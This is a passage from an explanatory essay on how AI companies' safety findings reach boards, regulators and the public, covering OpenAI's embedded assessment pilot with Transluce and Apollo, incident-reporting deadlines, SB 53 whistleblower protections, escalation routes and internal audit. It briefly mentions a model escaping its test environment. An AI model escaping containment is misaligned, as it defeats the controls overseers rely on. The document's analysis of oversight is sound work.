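Transluce has given the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves which of the nonprofit's staff may take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Its staff will see raw records of a model's reasoning, the results of earlier tests and the documents that make up OpenAI's safety cases.

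If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. This may be the most useful part of the arrangement for OpenAI's internal evaluators, because if Transluce finds that a test they distrusted is unreliable, the finding reaches directors who can overrule the chief executive.

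According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, all but two of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business. That overlap is a reason to want findings made public as well, but the terms for publication are tighter. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outside researchers can test released models themselves, so the restriction applies to the models about which the public has no other source.

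### What the assessors can't hear

Staff often know about undocumented problems, so it matters whether assessors can talk to them. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

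Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also means a worried engineer can't use Apollo to bypass management. The engineer would have to reveal the worry to the company first, weeks after three safety researchers lost their jobs in a dispute that partly concerned contact with METR. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

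Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. Mowshowitz was pleased with the assessments, since nobody had forced OpenAI to arrange them, but concluded that they didn't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like".

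OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson added that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The dispute had intensified by early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might not reach a definite result. The public knows about the problem because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*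 (2026) calls essential to the pilot. An internal evaluator who lacked the same data would not have that right.

### Deadlines and protections in law

Governments have begun to require companies to report some safety information to them. The reporting deadlines mostly apply after something has gone wrong.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
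| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours |
| The EU's code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an incident can come to light through automated monitoring, a user complaint or an employee report. Response teams investigate it, and the company then works out whether the law requires a report. If an evaluator calls a model's escape from a test environment an odd result rather than an incident, the process that could end with a notice to the state may never start.

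None of these deadlines would apply to the volunteer trial, because nothing has happened yet. SB 53's whistleblower protections help the evaluator more. They cover employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, which fits a risk unit well. A company may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

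An analyst who believes there is a 40% chance that a model substantially helps people make a virus may well have reasonable cause, but can't be sure how a court would view a 40-person trial whose result might be due to chance. The protection also doesn't cover newspaper interviews, and a product engineer who noticed the same problem would have to rely on the state's more general whistleblower law.

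SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and brief its officers and directors every quarter. People commonly give up on a warning because nobody replies, and these updates address that. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so the state becomes a second reader of the material that Transluce can't publish.

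The EU's code calls for companies that sign it to tell staff about their whistleblowing policy every year, and not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about severe risks. It also calls for independent outside evaluation of the most capable models in many cases.

### Who can start each route, and who can stop it

| Route | Who can start it | Who can block or weaken it | Does management know? |
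|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day letter | The IG | The president can dismiss the IG | Yes, before Congress does |
| Ministerial direction | The department's top official | The minister can overrule the objection, but only in writing | Yes |
| Breach report at Anthropic | Any employee | Investigators can reject it, but the board still hears of it | Yes, though perhaps not who sent it |
| Outside review at Anthropic | The trustees | No one in management, under the policy | Yes |
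| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by granting access | Anthropic can redact evidence or end the access | Yes |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreeing the scope | OpenAI can refuse access and request redactions | Yes |
| Report to California's attorney general | An employee who works on these risks | No one in the company | Not necessarily |

Only the last route lets an evaluator go outside the organization without management's knowledge, and it is the one an evaluator would be most afraid to use. With the other routes, management learns that something is happening, so leaders can correct mistakes and fix problems early.

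A credible outside route can also make people more willing to report inside first. Leaders who know that an evaluator could go to the attorney general have a reason to take an internal warning seriously, and an evaluator who sees them do so has no need to go further. The effect reverses if the company responds by restricting who sees test results, because evaluators would then have less to report, even with better legal protection.

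### An auditor who reads the file anyway

Most of these routes need a brave person to start them. Schuett's 2023 proposal for an internal audit function at AI companies avoids this problem, because auditors follow a board-approved plan and read the risk unit's files whether or not anyone has complained. He argued that such a team could find risk management practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also thought AI companies should do this before inventing anything new, since other industries already know how.

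Auditors also spare the evaluator the risk of going to the board in person. Suppose that leaders act on one warning in four, auditors discover half of the real dangers an evaluator leaves out, and being caught subtracts 20. The evaluator then flags anything above about 7% through the ordinary chain, because auditors will look for the warning there.

The proposal has weaknesses that its supporters would recognise from other industries. About half of the audit chiefs in Rittenberg and Miller's survey had been ordered to leave a risky area alone, so reporting to the board doesn't keep managers from interfering. Auditors also can't find a doubt that nobody wrote down, and few of them could tell a good virology experiment from a bad one. Without that expertise, they could still check whether every planned test appears in the launch file, whether the unit changed a threshold after seeing the results,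 and whether the public summary matches the private estimate. That last check would have caught the difference between "less than two" and "roughly two" before Anthropic published its report.
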